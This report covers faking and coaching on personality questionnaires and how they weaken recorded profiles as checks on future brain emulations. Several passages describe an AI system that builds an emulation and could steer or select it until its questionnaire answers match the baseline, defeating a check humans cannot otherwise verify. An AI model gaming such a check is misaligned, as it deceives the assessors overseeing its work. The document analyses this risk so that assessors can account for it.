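# Faking on Personality Questionnaires and the Use of Recorded Profiles to Check Brain Emulations

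## What a matching personality profile is supposed to show

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements about how a person usually behaves, thinks or feels. People rate how well each statement describes them, and a scoring key turns the ratings into a few trait scores that make up the person's profile. Psychologists use these questionnaires in research and in clinics, and employers give them to job applicants. The scores depend almost entirely on what people report about themselves, so someone who wants a particular result can often produce it.

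A small literature proposes also using recorded personality profiles to check whole-brain emulations. A whole-brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces a particular person's mind by reproducing the workings of that person's brain. One suggestion for testing whether the emulation resembles the person is to give it the same questionnaires the person filled in earlier, then compare the two sets of answers and the resulting profiles. A close match would count in the emulation's favour.

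Suppose an AI system has built the emulation. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons, so no team of people could check the emulation part by part. The assessor instead compares its scores on a standard personality questionnaire with the baseline, and all five trait scores fall within two points. How much the assessor learns from this match depends partly on the quality of the baseline and partly on whether the AI system could steer the emulation towards the recorded answers.

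It also depends on what the assessor hopes to infer. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if its outputs match the target's, regardless of its internal workings, and an emulation if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the author's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify its author's brain. A questionnaire holds much less. Fifty answers on a five-point scale contain at most 116 bits, about as much as fifteen characters of plain text.

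No human brain emulation exists yet, so checking one by questionnaire is a plan for the future. The largest brain map to date, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented in September 2026, is of a male fruit fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that running a full loop from sensation to movement on such a map is still a research problem. Stanford University is starting a project on the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes an AI model trained on scans of roughly 100 people, not an emulation of one of them.

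### From answers to a profile

The Big Five model describes differences in personality using five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (many questionnaires measure its opposite, neuroticism) and openness to experience (called intellect or imagination in some versions). The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of questionnaire items, includes a 50-item version with ten statements for each trait. Under its instructions, people are to describe themselves as they are now, not as they would like to be, and are promised confidentiality so that they can be honest. Someone recording a baseline for a later comparison can hardly be promised confidentiality, because an assessor will read their answers.

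Each statement has five possible answers, from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". IPIP's scoring rule gives these answers 1 to 5 points when agreement indicates more of the trait (a positively keyed item), and 5 to 1 points when it indicates less (a reverse-scored item). The trait score is the sum of the points for that trait's items. The questionnaire mixes the five traits together and alternates the direction of the items, to keep people reading and discourage them from giving the same answer all the way down the page.

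Here are five of the ten conscientiousness items, with one person's answers:

| Statement | Keying | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am always prepared | Positive | Moderately Accurate | 4 |
| Leave my belongings around | Reverse | Moderately Accurate | 2 |
| Pay attention to details | Positive | Very Accurate | 5 |
| Make a mess of things | Reverse | Very Inaccurate | 5 |
| Get chores done right away | Positive | Moderately Inaccurate | 2 |

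These come to 18 points. If the other five items add 16, the person's raw score is 34, on a scale from 10 to 50.

A raw score means little until one knows how other people score. Norms supply this: they are the mean and standard deviation of a comparison group. Many test publishers convert raw scores to T-scores, on which the group's mean is 50 and its standard deviation is 10:

T = 50 + 10 × (raw score − group mean) / group standard deviation

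In a group with a mean of 34 and a standard deviation of 6 (figures invented for this example), the person above has a T-score of 50. Suppose the same person changes two of the ten answers, denying that they leave their belongings around and claiming, with a "Very Accurate", to get chores done right away. Each change adds three points, so the raw score rises to 40 and the T-score to 60. In a normally distributed group, that moves the person from the middle to above about 84% of the others.

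The choice of norm group can matter a good deal. Twomey and Johnson (2022), in *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland*, used data from 18,591 people to make separate tables for three age groups. IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* takes the stricter view that most published norms are misleading, and advises users to compute their own from the group they are testing. This problem affects an assessor comparing a person with that person's emulation less than it affects an employer, because the assessor converts both sets of answers with the same table.

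Assessors can use norms to judge how unusual the baseline is. IPIP suggests calling a score average if it lies within half a standard deviation of the mean. In a normal distribution, about 38% of people then count as average, 31% as low and 31% as high. The five traits are only roughly independent, but if they were fully independent, any one combination of five high or low scores, the rarest kind of profile, would fit about three people in a thousand, or nearly 3,000 residents in a city of a million.

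An assessor could require a closer match, but retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, limits how close a match to expect. If reliability is 0.80, another illustrative figure, the differences between people's first and second T-scores have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The original person, answering honestly both times, would land within two points of the baseline on all five traits only about once in a thousand retests. The emulation in the opening example matched its baseline more closely than the original person could be expected to.

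### Faking, and what can pass for it

Faking good means deliberately answering a questionnaire to look better than honest answers would make you look. The person who changed two answers was faking good if they knew that their belongings lay around the house. Impression management is psychologists' term for deliberately shaping how others see you. On a questionnaire, it is the deliberate part of socially desirable answering, which means giving the answers other people approve of.

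Self-deception is the part that is not deliberate. Some people sincerely believe they are tidier or calmer than they are, and answer accordingly. Their answer sheets can look exactly like those of people who are faking. NovoPsych, which supplies psychological tests to clinicians, includes a social desirability scale with one Big Five questionnaire and interprets a high score as a possible sign of impression management, self-deception or both.

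How to interpret a comparison with an emulation depends on whether self-deception or impression management shaped the baseline. Self-deception is part of the person, so a faithful emulation should have the same flattering beliefs about itself and give the same inflated answers, and the match would be genuine. Impression management depends much more on the occasion. Many people shift their scores when applying for a job, so a baseline completed then combines an honest self-description with whatever the applicant thought the employer wanted. An emulation of that person, answering with no job in prospect, might well be candid and fail to match. An emulation that did match would have reproduced the applicant's adjustments for the employer as well as the personality.

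Carelessness is a separate problem, since careless people are not aiming for any particular score. Someone who marked "Very Accurate" beside all ten conscientiousness statements, including the ones that contradict each other, would get a raw score of 34, the same as the attentive person in the example. An assessor can see the carelessness in the individual answers, but not if only the five trait scores are on file.

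If years pass between the questionnaire and the brain scan, illness, a new job or age may also have changed the person. An accurate emulation would reproduce the person as they were at the scan, so the profiles would differ even though nobody had faked anything or been careless.

### Proposals to copy or check a person by questionnaire

The idea of using questionnaires this way predates any serious prospect of emulating a brain. In *Consciousness and Culture*, the American sociologist William Sims Bainbridge (2023) looks back on a study he published in 2012, which collected questionnaire answers by mobile phone from 3,267 US residents. He proposed that such data could later guide artificial agents "calibrated to match" the personality profiles of specific people. By the definitions above, those agents would be simulations. Their builders would use the profile as a specification, and a match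 would show that the calibration had worked.

The data also show how closely people's descriptions of themselves are tied to what they admire. Bainbridge's app asked respondents to rate each of 100 Big Five items twice, once for how good it is for a person to have the attribute and once for how far they had it themselves. It eventually had 5,081 respondents. The two ratings correlated at 0.64 for "have a rich vocabulary" and 0.54 for "love order and regularity", but only 0.13 for "find it difficult to get down to work", which few people would boast of. Bainbridge concludes that both questions measure, to a significant extent, how much the respondent values the trait. A less worrying explanation is that people come to value the traits they already have, and correlations alone cannot distinguish between the two. Either way, an agent calibrated to the self-ratings may copy some of a person's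 ideals along with their habits.

Bainbridge acknowledges these limits. He writes that for complete validity one might also want measures based on how the person behaves in many real settings. He considers the Big Five "only a starting point" for describing an individual in serious detail. When he kept every dimension that met a standard statistical cut-off, he got 15.

The same 2012 journal issue carried a plan by Martine Rothblatt, who leads the Terasem Movement, an organisation devoted to preserving minds through technology. Her Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment, intended to run for decades, relies on psychologists instead of a scoring key like Bainbridge's. As Bainbridge quotes the plan, experts review a person's digitized interactions, other expert interviews assess software meant to embody the same person, and the experimenters compare the two assessments. Interviews have an advantage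 over a fixed list of statements, because a psychologist can follow up an odd answer or ask about something unexpected. But the software draws on a database of the same interactions that the experts review to assess the person. Agreement between the two assessments would show that the software had used its database well, but might provide little evidence about whether the software is conscious, which is what Rothblatt wants to test.

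The fullest proposal for brain emulations in the strict sense is *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), by Linssen and Koene, two members of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on the subject. They assume that emulation will one day work and ask how its builders should choose among designs. Every design decision, from the size of the time step to the number of bits that represent a synapse, trades accuracy against computing resources. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the real person's, and suggest measuring it by profiling both on a battery of standardized tests.

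Their battery is much broader than a personality questionnaire. It begins with the firing patterns of the simulated neurons and goes on to mazes, memory tasks, language tests and questions about specific events in the person's life. Personality and other self-report measures are a small part of it, and an unusual one, because a tester cannot look up the right answer to "Am always prepared" as they could for a memory task. Some kind of behavioural test is hard to avoid because, as Linssen and Koene point out, nobody can yet, in general, read the meaning of neural activity from the spikes, so a close match in firing patterns is difficult to interpret.

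Once fidelity is a number, builders can try to raise it, and Linssen and Koene want them to optimize models for the highest fidelity that a given budget allows. They expect competing companies to pursue high fidelity at low cost, which would give those companies a commercial reason to do well on whatever tests are in use. They also warn that a test metric is not "itself a score to improve", by which they mean that the emulation of a person with dyslexia should have dyslexia too, and that builders should not count a better reading score as success. This warning does not rule out fitting to the profile, that is, adjusting or selecting an emulation until its answers reproduce the baseline. A match obtained in that way is much weaker evidence than one that nobody aimed at. Selection alone would be enough to produce one. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) lists the discarding of imperfect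 emulations during model selection among the field's ethical problems, and if a questionnaire decides which candidates are imperfect, the emulations that are kept will match the baseline.

Linssen and Koene discuss faking briefly and are fairly optimistic about it. They accept that test takers may fake good or bad, exaggerate, or answer carelessly or at random, but reply that test designers can build in measures of inconsistency and exaggeration. One reliability check they mention, splitting a test into two halves and comparing the results, should catch random answering. It is less likely to catch someone who fakes consistently throughout, because both halves would agree. They also have only the test taker's motives in mind, whereas someone assessing an AI-built emulation has to consider the builder's motives as well.

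Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests a "necessary, but not sufficient" criterion of fidelity. No accepted battery exists, and it is unclear which scores should count as adequate. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise report that the field has no standardized criteria for evaluation.

It may be too strong to say that a good emulation must match the original person's personality profile. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body would itself change people, and that their personality, needs, desires and goals could all shift. They think this would confound personality and spirituality tests most, and suggest running a first battery directly after the upload, under defined conditions, before the new life changes how the person sees themselves. If they are right, a good emulation could fail to match its baseline some months later, and it would need explaining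 if an emulation's answers never changed.

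## How far people shift their scores when something is at stake

An old job application is one likely source of a baseline, and the applicant had a reason to fake good. Psychologists have three main ways of measuring how far people shift their scores in that situation, and the estimates vary a good deal with the method.

### Three research designs

In laboratory studies, researchers ask volunteers to answer a questionnaire honestly and then again as the ideal job candidate would, or they give the two instructions to separate groups. *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Viswesvaran and Ones. In it, people who answered both ways raised their scores by amounts ranging from 0.47 standard deviations on agreeableness to 0.93 on emotional stability. Psychologists call a difference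 measured in standard deviations an effect size, or d, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A d of 0.93 is about nine T-score points.

These studies show what people can do when they try. To see what applicants actually do, researchers have often compared them with people who have nothing to gain, such as employees already in the job. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 comparisons of applicants with non-applicants. The applicants scored higher by 0.45 on conscientiousness and 0.44 on emotional stability, but only by 0.13 on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. For some jobs, including sales, the order of the traits by size of difference changed substantially, which suggests that applicants raise their scores on the traits they think the job calls for.

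*The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* (Rosse, Stecher and colleagues, 1998) is a typical comparison of this kind. It covered 197 people applying for jobs at a property management firm in a Colorado ski resort, such as housekeeper or front desk clerk, and 73 people who already did those jobs. The employees knew that the results were for research and that their managers would not see them. Deliberate distortion was significantly greater among the applicants and varied a lot between them.

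Comparing applicants with employees is an imperfect way to measure faking because the groups differ in other ways too. Employees have already been through selection, and some who did not suit the job have left. If that raises the employees' honest scores, the comparison will understate how much the applicants are faking. Huber and colleagues add that the two groups may not take the test equally seriously.

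Testing the same people twice, once as applicants and once when nothing depends on the result, avoids most of this. Hu and Connelly (2021) pooled 20 such studies in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*. People described themselves more favourably as applicants, and their scores varied slightly less. The average shift was about 0.59 for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion, according to a summary in ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026). The extraversion shift is four times Birkeland and colleagues' figure. The difference could come from the mix of jobs, or from comparing applicants with themselves instead of with other people.

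Hu and Connelly also found larger shifts when people took the high-stakes test first. One possible reason is that people who have already answered honestly remember some of their answers and stay close to them. Another is regression to the mean. If researchers can retest only the applicants who got the job, and the employer chose them partly for their high scores, some of those scores were high by luck and will fall on the second test even if nobody faked.

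*Testing personality in student selection* (Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer, 2025) used the opposite order. 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria filled in a voluntary questionnaire while registering, then answered the same items as part of the entrance examination. Scores on all five traits rose. The table compares these shifts with those from the other two designs.

| Trait | Instructed to fake (Viswesvaran and Ones, as cited by Huber and colleagues) | Applicants against non-applicants (Birkeland and colleagues) | Same people, low stakes then high (Weissenbacher and colleagues) |
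|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Agreeableness | 0.47 | 0.19 (as cited by Huber and colleagues) | 0.19 |

The 0.92 for emotional stability among the Austrian applicants is similar to a laboratory result, partly because Weissenbacher and colleagues divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores themselves, as is usual when comparing groups, gives about 0.77. The applicants also had more room to raise their scores on this trait than on conscientiousness. Before the examination, when nothing was at stake, they averaged 3.48 on a five-point scale for emotional stability and 4.30 for conscientiousness, so many were already near the top of the conscientiousness scale. Some may have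 described themselves a little too favorably even then, since they had just been registering for the course.

### Why people fake more in the laboratory

The simplest reason is that everyone in a laboratory study is told to fake, whereas some applicants answer honestly and bring down the average. Suppose applicants who fake conscientiousness raise their scores by 0.89, as the volunteers did, but only half of applicants fake. The average then rises by about 0.45, the figure Birkeland and colleagues found. The close match is probably a coincidence, because applicants who fake also seem to do it less thoroughly than the volunteers. Michael Campion reviewed 112 articles on faking for *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007), a discussion among former journal editors, and concluded that real applicants do not fake as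 much as they could.

Job applicants have reasons to limit how much they fake. An interviewer may ask about an answer, and a successful applicant has to do the job. Many people also dislike lying. A volunteer told to pose as the perfect candidate is not lying to anyone and risks nothing.

The instruction may also change how people answer. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, distinguish exaggeration, in which people start from what they believe about themselves and make it sound better, from reactive responding, in which they ignore those beliefs and give whatever answer they think the organisation wants. Exaggerated answers still contain a good deal of information about the person, but reactive answers show little more than the person's idea of a good employee.

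When people are told to fake, their rank order often changes. Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022), in *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, cite several laboratory studies in which honest and faked scores from the same people correlated at less than 0.50. They note that the rank order of real applicants seems to change less. Huber and colleagues similarly warn that participants in a 1999 experiment faked so thoroughly that their scores retained almost none of the true differences between them. A statistical correction could hardly have recovered those differences.

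To approximate a real job application more closely, Huber and colleagues gave some participants a subtle incentive to fake instead of an instruction. They expected this to inflate scores moderately, as incentives had in earlier studies. This is a useful compromise, but a small bonus for an online task is a much weaker incentive than a job that someone needs.

### How many applicants fake

An average shift could come from everyone faking a little or from a few people faking a lot. Estimates of how many applicants fake come mostly from retesting people and from asking them whether they faked in a way that protects their anonymity.

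Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, asked people who had applied for a job to complete the same questionnaire again, this time honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores as applicants. The range is wide because scores vary by chance from one sitting to the next, and the estimate depends on how large a difference the researchers put down to chance. With the retest reliability of 0.80 used earlier as an illustration, only about one honest person in twenty would score ten or more T-score points higher as an applicant than on the retest. A ten-point cut-off would therefore misclassify few honest people as fakers, but it would miss most people who had raised their scores by only four or five points. A lower cut-off would identify more fakers but also misclassify more honest people.

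Asking people directly has an obvious drawback, since those who lied to an employer may lie to a researcher. The randomized response technique gets round this with dice. König, Langer and colleagues, in *Economic predictors of differences in interview faking between countries*, had participants roll a die before each question about their behaviour when applying for a job. Those who rolled a 1 or a 2 were to mark "true" whatever they had done, and everyone else was to answer honestly. A "true" on the answer sheet therefore incriminates nobody, because it may be the die's doing. But the researchers know that the die accounts for a third of all answers on average, so for a large group:

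share marking "true" = 1/3 + 2/3 × share who really did it

If 54.7% of the group mark "true", subtracting a third and dividing by two thirds gives 32%, which matches an estimate that about 32% of job applicants in the United States exaggerate their good qualities. Later writers sometimes credit this estimate to König, Hafsteinsson and colleagues, who took the American results from earlier work. Their own data, published in 2011, came from Iceland and Switzerland, where they found significantly lower rates.

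The die adds noise, so if the true rate is 32%, a researcher needs roughly two and a half times as many people to get the same precision as with a direct question. The method also depends on people following an odd instruction. Someone who has never exaggerated may refuse to mark "true" just because they rolled a 2, which makes faking look rarer than it is. König, Langer and colleagues report that a considerable number of people in every country did not fully follow the rules, and that they excluded those who admitted it. Their questions were about job interviews, and nearly all the participants were students or recent graduates, so the results apply only roughly to questionnaires.

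In their comparison of 20 countries, faking was more common where incomes were more unequal (a correlation of 0.53), but was almost unrelated to national wealth or unemployment. This may mean that people fake more when they have more to win or lose, but the evidence from only 20 countries is weak.

Tett and Simonet list estimates of the share of applicants who fake, from about 14% in the 1960s to 30% and even 62% in more recent work, and take them as a sign that faking is growing. It may be, but the studies used different methods and definitions of faking, and the choice of cut-off alone can move an estimate from 30% to 50%. A third of applicants is a reasonable but very rough working figure for a high-stakes questionnaire.

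### How a minority can take most of the places

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs and the employer hires those who score highest on conscientiousness. The applicants' honest scores are normally distributed. Thirty per cent of applicants fake, each adding one standard deviation to their score, and faking is unrelated to how conscientious they are.

If everyone had answered honestly, the 300 fakers would have won about 30 of the 100 places. With faking, they win about 70, so about 40 honest applicants lose places they would otherwise have won. An honest applicant now has to score in roughly the top 4% to be hired, while a faker only needs to be someone whose honest answers would have scored in the top 23%.

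The fakers' share of those hired depends heavily on how selective the employer is. If half the applicants get jobs, the share is only about 46%. Watrin and colleagues describe an extreme case in which three applicants out of a hundred fake and get the only three vacancies because of their inflated scores, so everyone hired has an invalid score.

The usual statistics show almost none of this. In the example, the group's average score rises by only 0.3 standard deviations, less than the shifts in conscientiousness that Birkeland and colleagues and Hu and Connelly found. The recorded scores still correlate at 0.91 with the honest ones. If honest scores predicted job performance with a correlation of 0.20, the recorded scores would predict it at about 0.18, a drop that few studies are large enough to detect. Rosse and colleagues argued in 1998 that a correlation describes the whole group, so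 it can stay almost the same even when faking changes who scores highest and gets hired.

Griffith and colleagues retested real applicants and found changes in rank order large enough to alter hiring decisions. Donovan, Dwight and Schneider also tested the same people twice in *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures* (2014), and Tett and Simonet report that the results were similar.

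### Whether faking damages prediction

Employers use personality questionnaires because the scores predict outcomes such as how a supervisor will later rate the person's work. The correlation between the scores and such an outcome is the questionnaire's predictive validity. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether faking lowers it. When Campion counted the studies up to 2002, eight had found that it did and ten that it did not.

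Newer evidence leans towards the view that faking lowers validity. Tett and Simonet cite a 2017 comparison of four pairs of samples by Jeong and colleagues, in which validity averaged 0.28 for existing employees and only 0.08 for people tested as applicants. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, a much larger 2025 meta-analysis by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, found that validity in matched studies, which compare like with like, was 0.27 when little was at stake and 0.12 when a lot was. Squaring these correlations shows that scores accounted for about 7% of the differences in performance when stakes were low and about 1.5% when they were high. In unmatched studies the gap was much smaller, 0.17 against 0.13. The unmatched studies provide far more data, including 215 high-stakes samples, but they mix different jobs, questionnaires and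 measures of performance, and any of these differences could hide or imitate an effect of faking.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues pooled 80 pairs of samples, each with one honest sample and one motivated to fake. They found that validity fell by 0.05 to 0.08, depending on the trait. The questionnaires kept between 64% and 72% of their validity, compared with only 44% in the matched studies of Loy and colleagues. The smaller loss is a little surprising, because 55 of the 80 motivated samples had faked on instruction, which ought to make the damage look worse. Validity also fell in the 25 pairs that involved real applicants.

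Some studies have found no reliable difference. Watrin and colleagues put the validity of conscientiousness at 0.18 for employees and 0.14 for applicants, a difference in the expected direction but not statistically significant. They had only ten applicant samples. Only about 12% of the studies they found had tested real applicants and later measured their performance, and they regard the question as open.

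*Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) reports the clearest negative result. The researchers gave the same questionnaire to existing and applying consumers of two large financial institutions, in samples of 2,942 and 2,880 people. The applicants showed signs of impression management, but the questionnaire's validity did not differ significantly between the groups. The study also avoids a common problem in hiring research, where only people who are hired receive performance ratings.

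The result is still weaker evidence against harm than it looks. The participants were consumers, not job applicants, and what makes a good customer may differ from what makes a good employee. The samples may also have been too small to detect a small loss. If each was split about evenly between the two groups, a loss of 0.15, the gap in the matched studies of Loy and colleagues, would almost certainly have shown up. A loss of 0.05, the low end of what Speer and colleagues found, would usually have gone unnoticed. The result is therefore evidence against the larger estimate, at least in that setting, but very little evidence against the smaller one.

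Judging by these studies together, faking probably lowers validity, perhaps by a third and possibly by more than half. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, a review by Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), similarly concludes that faking lowers validity but leaves a useful amount. Validity is not very high even without faking, and most of the editors who took part in the discussion with Campion thought this was a bigger problem than faking.

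### Can faking be a good sign?

Some psychologists think it is a mistake to treat faking as contamination at all. Tett and Simonet call the two camps "faking is bad" and "faking is good", and belong firmly to the first. (Tett is also one of the co-authors of the meta-analysis by Loy and colleagues.)

The case for faking is that people often have to manage impressions at work. John Hollenbeck, one of the editors, remarked that someone who cannot fake a questionnaire item would struggle to smile all day working at Disney. Applicants who can work out what an employer wants and present themselves that way may well do the same with customers and bosses. Tett and Simonet cite some evidence for this, including research in which people who were better at spotting what a selection test was measuring also did better at work, and another study in which supervisors gave higher ratings to people who had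 faked more.

Robert Hogan and his colleagues argue that people always present an identity they want others to accept, on a questionnaire as much as at work, so there is no honest self-description to compare their answers with. In 2007 they compared rejected applicants' scores with the same people's scores when they reapplied six months later, and found hardly any increase. They summed up their view as "all faking all the time" and concluded that faking does not matter.

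The retest does not support so strong a conclusion. Both tests were high-stakes, so someone who faked the first time could have faked again and gotten the same scores. The relevant studies compare high stakes with low stakes, and they do find that scores shift. Tett and Simonet also cite two later studies in which applicants' scores rose considerably on a second attempt.

The claim about useful social skills is more plausible, but the evidence on prediction counts against it. If skill at faking predicted job performance as well as the trait itself does, validity should hold steady or rise when the stakes are high. On average it seems to fall. Particular jobs could still be exceptions. Sales is the obvious candidate, but the studies Tett and Simonet cite have mixed results. One found that people who faked more sold more, while another found no relationship between impression management and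 retail sales.

Their own main argument does not depend on whether validity falls. They imagine a firm that wants to hire conscientious wedding planners. If high scores come partly from applicants' skill at guessing what the firm wants, the scores no longer measure conscientiousness alone, even if they still predict who will do well. The supervisor's rating may have the same problem, because an employee who is good at making an impression can also impress a supervisor. A firm that values this skill could test for it directly.

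Huber and colleagues similarly found in their experiment that faking made scores on ordinary rating scales correlate better with the outcomes, even though it made them worse measures of the traits. Most of those outcomes were also self-reports, such as how helpful people said they were to their colleagues, so people inclined to flatter themselves could have raised both their personality scores and their reported outcomes.

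Tett and Simonet are less convincing about what fakers are like. They expect people who fake a questionnaire to be deceitful at work too, and cite a study in which faking on conscientiousness was associated with more misconduct. That is hard to reconcile with the higher supervisor ratings in the research cited by the other camp, unless the fakers were also good at hiding their misconduct. Among the Austrian applicants, the more conscientious people inflated their emotional stability more, although Weissenbacher and colleagues had predicted they would inflate it less. But none of the characteristics they measured explained much about who faked. Tett and Simonet also forecast that personality testing for jobs will collapse once everyone learns to fake, which is speculative and rests partly on the doubtful claim that faking has increased since the 1960s.

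An employer can reasonably choose between the two camps on practical grounds, because a score that predicts good work is useful whatever it measures. A baseline has to describe the person, so someone recording one can't choose on those grounds.

### What the circumstances of recording do to a baseline

Subtracting the average shift from an old job application profile to correct for faking, say five or six T-score points for conscientiousness, would give the wrong score for nearly everyone. In the hiring example, the average rose by three points because three in ten applicants raised their scores by ten points and the rest didn't change theirs. Subtracting three points from every score would make the honest profiles three points too low and leave the faked ones seven points too high.

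Scores depend on which job a person applied for, as well as on whether they were applying for one. An applicant for a sales job may have raised their scores on different traits than an applicant for an accounting job, so a file that omits the job leaves out part of what shaped the scores. Faked profiles also tend to look alike. Rosse and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which applicants' answers shared a strong "ideal employee" pattern that was absent from students' answers. The closer a profile is to this pattern, the less it helps identify the person who filled in the questionnaire.

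No job depends on a questionnaire filled in for a future emulation, but the stakes may not be low. The person might want to be remembered as kinder or calmer than they are, or might be unusually frank because they want the copy to be accurate. None of the three research designs covers this situation, and we can't tell from the effect sizes for job applicants which is more likely.

An assessor needs to know at least when the person completed the baseline, who was going to read it and what depended on the result. A second set of answers, given when nothing was at stake, would be even more useful because it would show how far that person's scores shift. The file should also include the order of the two sets, since people who answered honestly first may shift less when the stakes rise.

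## What coaching adds, and how well people can aim at a chosen profile

Most applicants who fake a personality questionnaire guess which traits the employer wants, how their answers will turn into scores and whether anyone will notice. Coaching replaces some of these guesses with information from a training course, a video, an advice book or a few lines of instructions.

A coach can teach applicants which traits the employer wants, so they know which answers to change and which to leave alone. A coach can also teach them how the scoring works, so they know how far to change each answer, and how assessors look for faking, so they know which flattering answers to avoid. Assessors commonly use an honesty scale, a set of items meant to reveal faking. Some of these items describe "unlikely virtues" that hardly anyone can honestly claim.

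Advice on scoring and advice on detection can have opposite effects. The most extreme answer to each item scores best, but someone who worries about getting caught may give less extreme answers.

### What the coaching experiments found

*The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* (Alliger, Lilienfeld and Mitchell, 1996) reports the first experiment on coaching people for integrity tests, which employers use to screen for theft and other misconduct. An overt integrity test asks about dishonesty directly, while a covert one uses personality items whose purpose is harder to see. The researchers divided people into five groups. One simply took the tests, one was told to fake good, and three were coached for the overt test, the covert test or both. The coaching consisted of simple rules for answering the items and advice on keeping honesty scale scores down.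 Everyone took both tests and an intelligence test.

On the overt test, the uncoached fakers raised their scores a little and the coached groups raised theirs much more. On the covert test, neither faking nor coaching seemed to raise scores. A simple rule is easy to follow when an item is about stealing, but not when the test taker can't tell what it measures.

In a follow-up experiment, again with an overt and a personality-based test, coaching instead helped people hide their faking. Coached people had no real advantage in integrity scores over people simply told to fake good, but they largely avoided claiming unlikely virtues.

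Several things could explain why the two experiments disagree about the overt test. The uncoached fakers in the follow-up may already have pushed their scores close to the top, leaving little for coaching to add. The coached people may also have held back on the integrity items to stay believable. Finally, the follow-up taught people how to make a favourable impression, which may be less useful than rules written for a specific test.

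Coaching had a much larger effect on Big Five scores in an experiment with 192 people, all of whom had a reason to fake. Some of them watched a coaching video. The researchers also gave some people a time limit, which made no significant difference. Coached people scored higher on all five traits, by 0.76 standard deviations on average, so the average coached faker scored above about 78% of the uncoached ones. An exploratory simulation suggested that an effect this large would change who got hired. On the impression management scale, coached people scored only 0.06 higher, which was not statistically significant.

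The figure of 0.06 compares coached fakers with uncoached fakers, so it means that the coached group looked about as suspicious as the others, not that they looked honest. Coaching raised their scores by three quarters of a standard deviation at no extra risk of discovery. The follow-up on integrity tests supports the stronger claim that coaching can make fakers look less suspicious. If an assessor has an old job application on file, a low score on the honesty scale could therefore mean that the applicant was honest or that they had prepared well.

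### Two paragraphs about scoring

Very little coaching may be enough. In *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored*, König and Jansen (2017) tested 187 Swiss management assistants attending a course on job selection. The participants read an advertisement for an invented job that hinted at all of the Big Five traits, asking, for example, for someone "open for new challenges" and emotionally even-tempered. They then answered a 60-item questionnaire on those traits as if applying, with a prize of 50 Swiss francs for the best 5%, and answered it again honestly half an hour later.

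The groups differed only in two paragraphs of their instructions. One group learned that assessors average the answers to all the items for a trait, after reversing the negative ones. The other group read about online testing instead. The researchers measured faking by how far each person's score as an applicant lay above or below the score predicted from their honest one.

The table compares the effect of these two paragraphs with that of the coaching video. Both columns show how much higher the coached group scored than an uncoached group that was also trying to get a job.

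| Trait | Coaching video (192 people) | Two paragraphs on scoring (König and Jansen, 187 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Openness | 0.91 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Agreeableness | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Emotional stability | 0.67 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The video helped most with extraversion and openness, the two traits that real applicants raised least in the comparison by Birkeland and colleagues. Perhaps people already know that employers like conscientious workers but need a coach to tell them that sociability and curiosity also matter. In the Swiss experiment, everyone had already learned this from the advertisement, so only knowledge of the scoring could make a difference. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two experiments also used different people and materials.

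The scoring rule is simple, but some applicants need to be told it because they expect psychologists to use a sophisticated method, and so they fake less than they could. In earlier interviews that König and Jansen describe, some applicants thought employers would prefer answers in the middle of the scale, because extreme answers might look obstinate. Others believed the test checked their consistency, so after answering one item honestly, they hesitated to fake a similar one.

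The experiment may understate the value of knowing the rule, because both groups had read that "strongly agree" is the best answer for a desirable trait. Yet few participants fully used what they knew. On conscientiousness, 12 of the 93 informed participants reached the maximum score, compared with 2 of the 94 others. Nobody in either group reached it on extraversion, openness or agreeableness. König and Jansen suggest that participants may have failed to spot the desirable answer to some items or may have thought faking wrong, and they note that the Swiss do not appear to fake much. Participants also had less reason to try because no real job was at stake.

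### Raising only the traits that matter

In all these experiments, higher scores were better, or at least looked better. Reproducing a recorded profile is different because some scores have to be low or average. To do it, people must first be able to change their scores on some traits without changing their scores on others.

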